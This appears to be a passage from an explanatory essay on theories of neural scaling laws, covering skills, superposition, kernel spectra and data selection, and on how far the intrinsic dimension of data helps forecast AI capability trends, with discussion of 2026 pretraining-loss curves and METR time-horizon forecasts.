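Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive power laws without assuming that data lie on a manifold. They suppose that a model learns separate skills or facts, starting with those most often useful. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the skills not yet learned after the first n have a total frequency of about n^(−α), and the reducible loss is proportional to that total. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, so α is also the scaling exponent.

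If a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples has a frequency proportional to 1/D. The number of skills learned, n, then grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the exponent for data is α/(1+α), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters.

The researchers built a dataset with this structure from 500 hidden-parity problems that occurred at different frequencies. The networks learned each problem abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted.

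The evidence from language is much looser. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 implies skill frequencies that fall with a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 correct predictions of the smallest Pythia model by how similarly training on them would change the model's parameters, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Predictions of most words also improved gradually as models grew, so each prediction would have to depend on many skills.

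Sharma and Kaplan also note that data exponents are usually slightly larger than parameter exponents, the reverse of the prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the model predicts parameter exponents accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. According to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), theoretical derivations probably cannot explain the full range of measured exponents.

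### Features that share directions

A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract features, in vectors with at most a few thousand coordinates, so it cannot give them all orthogonal directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that the resulting interference between features sets the scaling exponent.

The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions therefore have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss from interference falls in proportion to 1/m.

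They tested this on a small network that had to compress and reconstruct 10,240 features. When the network represented only the most frequent features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the skills model. When the network represented all the features, the loss fell as about 1/m for three very different frequency distributions. The distribution changed this rate only when the frequencies were highly uneven.

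Four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, gave a width exponent of 0.91. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 for parameters converts to 0.88 for width. Both match the small network's exponent well, but that network has none of the layers that process text in a real model, so the match cannot show that interference is the main source of real models' loss.

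### Spectra and feature learning

Some networks behave like a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. A kernel breaks functions down into patterns ranked by how quickly the network learns them, and the strengths of these patterns form the kernel's spectrum. Bahri and colleagues showed that if the i-th strength falls as i^(−(1+a)), the loss in the resolution-limited regime falls with exponent a. Dimension affects a because higher-dimensional spaces have more patterns at every level of detail, so the strengths of a smooth kernel can fall more slowly. The manifold account is therefore one explanation for a power-law spectrum, but there are others.

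*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) models networks that change their kernel as they learn. In the model, the loss of a fixed-kernel network falls with training time t as t^(−β), where a small β means that the kernel suits the task badly. If β is below 1, the loss of a network that adapts its kernel falls as t^(−2β/(1+β)) instead. For β = 0.1, halving the loss then takes 45 times as much training on the same data, rather than 1,024 times. The exponent for the number of parameters does not change.

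In one experiment, every input lay on a circle, so the intrinsic dimension d was 1. The training-time exponent still varied with the smoothness of the target function and the type of unit in the network, and it closely matched the predictions. The predictions also held for a million generated handwritten digits, but networks trained on five million images like those in CIFAR-10 eventually improved faster than predicted.

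### Tests from 2026

The four accounts disagree about what would change the parameter exponent:

| Account | What sets the exponent | Effect of different data | Effect of a different network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on a manifold | Intrinsic dimension | Changes it if d changes | Changes it only if the network's representations have a different d |
| Skills | How fast skill frequencies fall | Changes it | None |
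| Shared directions | Geometry of the network's vectors | None, unless frequencies are very uneven | Changes it if features stop overlapping |
| Spectra | Kernel and target function together | Changes it | Changes it |

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent for data from two properties of text. First, the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P, so a model can detect links only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Second, when the model can use n earlier tokens, the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). Setting n to the longest detectable distance gives a data exponent of γ/(2β).

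The predicted exponent was 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. The team trained models of two designs from scratch, and their results matched both predictions with no adjustable parameters in the formula. Here the data determine the exponent through correlations rather than intrinsic dimension. The test covered correlations across only a few tens of tokens, far fewer than current models can use.

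Liu and Gore (2026) argue in their position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents of current language models are nearly independent of the data. They combine the 1/width law with a similar 1/depth law. The number of parameters, N, grows as width² × depth, so if width and depth grow together, each grows as N^(1/3) and the loss falls with α = 1/3. They attribute a further exponent of 1/3, for training time, to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Dividing computation optimally between model size and data gives an exponent of 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much computation.

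Their formulas fit the Chinchilla, Pythia and Farseer families well, but the Pythia fit is weak evidence. They fixed the width and depth exponents in advance, then fitted three numbers, including the loss floor, to the final losses of only six models.

Liu and Gore suggest that the lower exponents Cagnetta and colleagues found describe an earlier stage of training. Part of the gap may also arise because Cagnetta and colleagues seem to have fitted power laws to the whole loss, including the floor.

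In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that networks trained on random walks on graphs followed scaling laws even when the data contained no power laws. But when they trained on increasingly simplified versions of natural language, the scaling exponents changed steadily, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the exponents are fixed. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) tested a theory based on intrinsic dimension, using language models that activate only some of their parts for each token. Estimates of the same theoretical quantity differed somewhat between experiments that enlarged the model and experiments that enlarged the dataset.

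### Choosing the examples

All the manifold theories assume that examples are drawn at random. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that with carefully chosen examples, error can fall faster than a power law as the dataset grows.

Suppose a learner must find the point on a line where the label changes from no to yes. A million random examples locate it to within about a millionth of the line's length, but a learner trained on only the two examples nearest the change, one on each side, does as well. Someone still had to collect the million, so selection reduces the examples used in training more than the examples gathered.

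Sorscher and colleagues analysed a linear classifier whose error falls as 1/n when it trains on n random examples. If it trains on only a fixed share of the pool, chosen as the hardest examples (those nearest the border between the classes), the error eventually follows the same power law. But if that share shrinks as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. This requires an accurate ranking of difficulty. If the model that ranks the examples has a border tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. With a small pool, it is better to keep the easiest examples.

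For image networks trained on selected parts of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, error also fell faster with more data than the power law predicts, over the range tested. The practical benefit on ImageNet was modest, because a ranking method that needs no labels could discard only about 20% of the images without loss of accuracy.

Selection can change the exponent while the data source and its intrinsic dimension stay the same, so the exponent does not depend on the source alone. Dimension can still limit what selection achieves. In d-dimensional data, the border between two classes generally has d − 1 dimensions, so the number of examples needed to trace an irregular border in fine detail grows exponentially with d − 1. The linear classifier avoids this because its border is flat.

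### How much dimension explains

The dimension of the data, d, explains the scaling exponent almost completely when the target function has no special structure and the experimenter controls d. On images, d predicts an exponent of roughly the right size in some cases, provided d is measured from the trained network rather than from the pixels.

So far, the dimension of data explains little about how fast language models improve with scale. Measured dimensions range from about 7 for the tokens of one passage to more than 90 for the last tokens of many passages, and the dimensions implied by scaling exponents range from 6 to 53. With ranges this wide, some measured value will always match some implied one. A power law is not evidence of a manifold either, because skill frequencies and overlapping features can also produce a power law.

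An experiment could separate these accounts by changing the dimension of a text collection while holding its correlations and skill frequencies fixed. Barkeshli and colleagues' simplified languages come closest to this, but simplifying a language probably changes all three.

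## What dimension can tell a forecaster of AI capabilities

A forecaster could use intrinsic dimension to estimate the limit of what AI can learn, how quickly it improves with more data or computation, or which fields will progress slowly. Sharma and Kaplan's rule that the scaling exponent is about 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension, addresses the rate of improvement but fits language poorly. The other two uses rest on looser reasoning.

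### Ceilings

To forecast that learning will never reach some ability, a forecaster needs a lower bound on the number of examples required. The lower bounds that depend on dimension apply only to the hardest functions in a class, and nobody has shown that any ordinary task is among them.

For photographs, with an intrinsic dimension of 43 and s = 1, the formula gives a requirement of 10^45 images. A forecaster who trusted it in 2012 would have ruled out the success that neural networks were about to achieve with 1.2 million images.

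The theorems are more useful for optimistic forecasts. An upper limit on the number of examples needed holds for every function in the class, including the target if it is as smooth as the theorem assumes. Low dimension and high smoothness together are therefore some evidence that a task is learnable, provided training finds a good network.

By late 2026, AI systems had abilities that a forecaster would have had no reason to expect from the dimension of data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of research-style mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI also says the model has helped solve long-open mathematical problems. The nearest thing to a dimension for mathematics is Anderson's estimate of 15 to 25 for sets of prompts. With d = 20 and s = 1, halving the squared error would take 2,048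 times as much data in the worst case, and a forecaster could not have predicted a 98% score from that figure. Benchmark scores don't establish general competence, but these show that a forecaster could have learned little from the worst case.

The one real limit on prediction is the loss floor L₀, which comes from randomness rather than dimension. A fair die is simple, but no model can predict it with an average loss below log 6, or about 1.79 nats per throw. The floor for text is unknown. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists this as one of four weaknesses of using loss to set limits on AI development.

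### Rates at a fixed method

If α is 4/d, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan's two measurements of d for language, about 7 and at least 90, imply that a model would need either about 3.4 times as many parameters or at least 5.9 million times as many, which is too wide a range for planning a budget.

A measured exponent, such as Liu and Gore's 1/6 for computation, is more useful to a forecaster than a dimension. But it describes one method, and developers often change their methods.

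Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of these changes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two and compared the computation needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient. At an exponent of 1/6, that would cut the reducible loss by 47% with no extra computation.

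The estimate is rough, because the largest training runs used only about 10^19 operations, tiny by current standards, and the benchmarks measured ability rather than loss. But it shows that a forecaster who extrapolates from the scaling exponent and assumes the method won't change will be too pessimistic, possibly by a lot.

Some changes don't involve training. Willison notes on his weblog that the software that let GPT-6 Astra keep its earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 raised the model's score and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000.

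### The pretraining losses of 2026

The best recent evidence on rates comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it is trained further by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Pachocki argues that a good predictor is also a good compressor of data, and that most of what modern AI can do draws on this one process.

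The published figures are log-perplexities, another name for cross-entropy loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI calculated them on code that the models had not trained on. A value of 0.91 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct next token was e^(−0.91), or 40%. The levels below are from Pachocki, as quoted in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

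| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, then measured the trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new rate.

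Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. If a developer uses four times as much computation each year and the exponent is 1/6, the reducible loss shrinks by about 21% a year, so each year's absolute fall is about 21% smaller than the last. If computation grows by the same factor each year and the method doesn't change, no value of the exponent makes the fall speed up.

The dimension of OpenAI's code presumably did not change in February 2026, so something else changed. The plot can't show what, because it only gives losses by date. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would separate larger training runs from better methods. Without that, nobody can calculate a scaling exponent from these figures.

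The LessWrong user gw proposes a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that a model finished around March 2026 included two years of ordinary research gains at once. OpenAI could then quickly use computing power that it had not been able to exploit. gw doesn't claim to be certain, only that this is the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, part of the fall comes from catching up and the new slope won't last.

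The flat years before the break fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Any normal rate of progress looks dramatic after a period like that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), citing METR's later updates, reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. It also gives a wider range for OpenAI's speed-up, from four to ten times depending on the fit.

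The measurements may also be distorted:

- OpenAI used a small set of held-out code, all from its own codebase. Newer models train on more code, so they may have improved on code more than on other text.
- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If a passage has a total loss of 910 over 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens, the average rises to 1.01 although the model predicts the text equally well. Without a correction for this, some real progress in 2024 would not show up, and the flat period would look flatter than it was.

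Neither problem obviously causes a sharp break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which the blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes as possible but doubtful.

### From loss to abilities

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but have capability scores of 127 and 149. The scale is apparently the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The leading models have gained about 16.6 points a year on that index, so the 22-point difference is well over a year of progress. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the pretraining loss can't reflect.

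Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts the capability index from the release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model. Among models with equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their improvement (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%) came without any change in loss. Measuring the loss on code, web text or other data made little difference, which weakens the worry about OpenAI's choice of code. However, 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

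Loss and ability also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that three of its four measures of ability accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a test of unusual programming problems that gives models only five attempts and no tools, did not accelerate. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's score on the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat when its abilities sped up. In 2026 its loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in the trend of the ability indices. METR tentatively suggests that loss and ability can improve at different rates because models also differ in how well they use a longer output.

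A smooth fall in loss can also produce an abrupt change in what a model achieves. If a task takes 100 steps and every step must be right, a model that gets 98% of steps right completes the task 13% of the time. A model that gets 99% right completes it 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right completes it 61% of the time. The average loss also weights every token equally, whether it decides the answer or closes a bracket.

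Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, gets a closer match between loss and ability by choosing the text carefully. Chai trained small models only on records of coding agents at work and measured their loss only on the commands and edits in such records. That loss tracks the number of real software tasks the models solve. A model with 22.8 million parameters (not counting its token vectors) solved 3 of 91 tasks, and one with 905 million solved 34. Loss on general text would be a poorer guide to what a model like this can do, so a forecaster has to know which text matters for an ability before using loss to predict it.

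Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the Kaplan of the 4/d theory, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But when OpenAI published its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The levels in the table were recorded afterwards.

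### Fields with little data

The best-known evidence that AI will progress slowly in some fields concerns the number of training examples rather than their dimension. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested 34 models that learn from pictures and their captions on about 4,000 concepts, such as particular animals or vehicles. They also counted how often each concept occurred in five training collections. Accuracy on a concept rose linearly as the number of examples rose exponentially. If ten times as many examples add ten percentage points, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% takes 10,000 times as many.

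This is a problem for rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a million pictures appears about 400 times in a collection of 400 million. To collect 10,000 examples without changing the mix of pictures, a developer would need ten billion pictures. The finding helps a forecaster more than an estimate of dimension does, because examples are easy to count and their number varies enormously between concepts.

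In 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues tested the same type of model on pictures containing combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data. They could accurately predict its performance from how often the individual objects had occurred. A model that had to see every pair of 1,000 objects would need examples of about half a million pairs, while one that recombines what it has learned needs examples of only the 1,000 objects. Models therefore still need a lot of data to learn rare objects, but not to handle rare combinations of common ones. Developers can also change the mix of training data, which probably accounts for part of the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han attribute to better data.

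Robotics is the standard example of a field short of data. People have put trillions of words online, but a recording of a robot's movements requires a robot, a simulator or a person wearing sensors. Dimension would give the wrong forecast here. An arm with seven joints has only seven directions in which its position can vary, far fewer than the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet. Yet progress in robotics has been slower than in image recognition. (A robot's cameras add the dimension of what it sees, but that does not make its pictures harder than other pictures.)

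New examples are much easier to produce in mathematics and coding. Mathematics has a large written record, and computers can check many answers, so developers can produce practice problems in bulk. Coding was once short of records of people working through tasks, but agents now produce thousands of records of their own work, and Chai's models trained only on these. A forecaster can better judge whether progress in a field will be slow by asking how easily new examples can be made and checked than by estimating the dimension of the old ones.

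### How published forecasts are made

Many current forecasts extend a trend in what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 380 in five years.

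Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that the growth must stay exponential. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every seven months, that would move a forecast date by about eight months. The forecast depends far more on the assumption that the trend continues. In METR's newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these abilities as getting harder to measure.

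Other forecasts model AI's effect on its own development. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a higher capability index lets AI do more research, which raises the index again. Davidson shortened his timelines after METR reported that AI was already speeding up AI research more than he had expected. The key unknown in these forecasts is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate even if computing power stays fixed.

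Intrinsic dimension is not an input to METR's trend or Davidson's loop. It could enter a forecast through a scaling exponent, but a forecaster who has measured the exponent doesn't need the dimension, because the measurement already includes any effect the dimension has.
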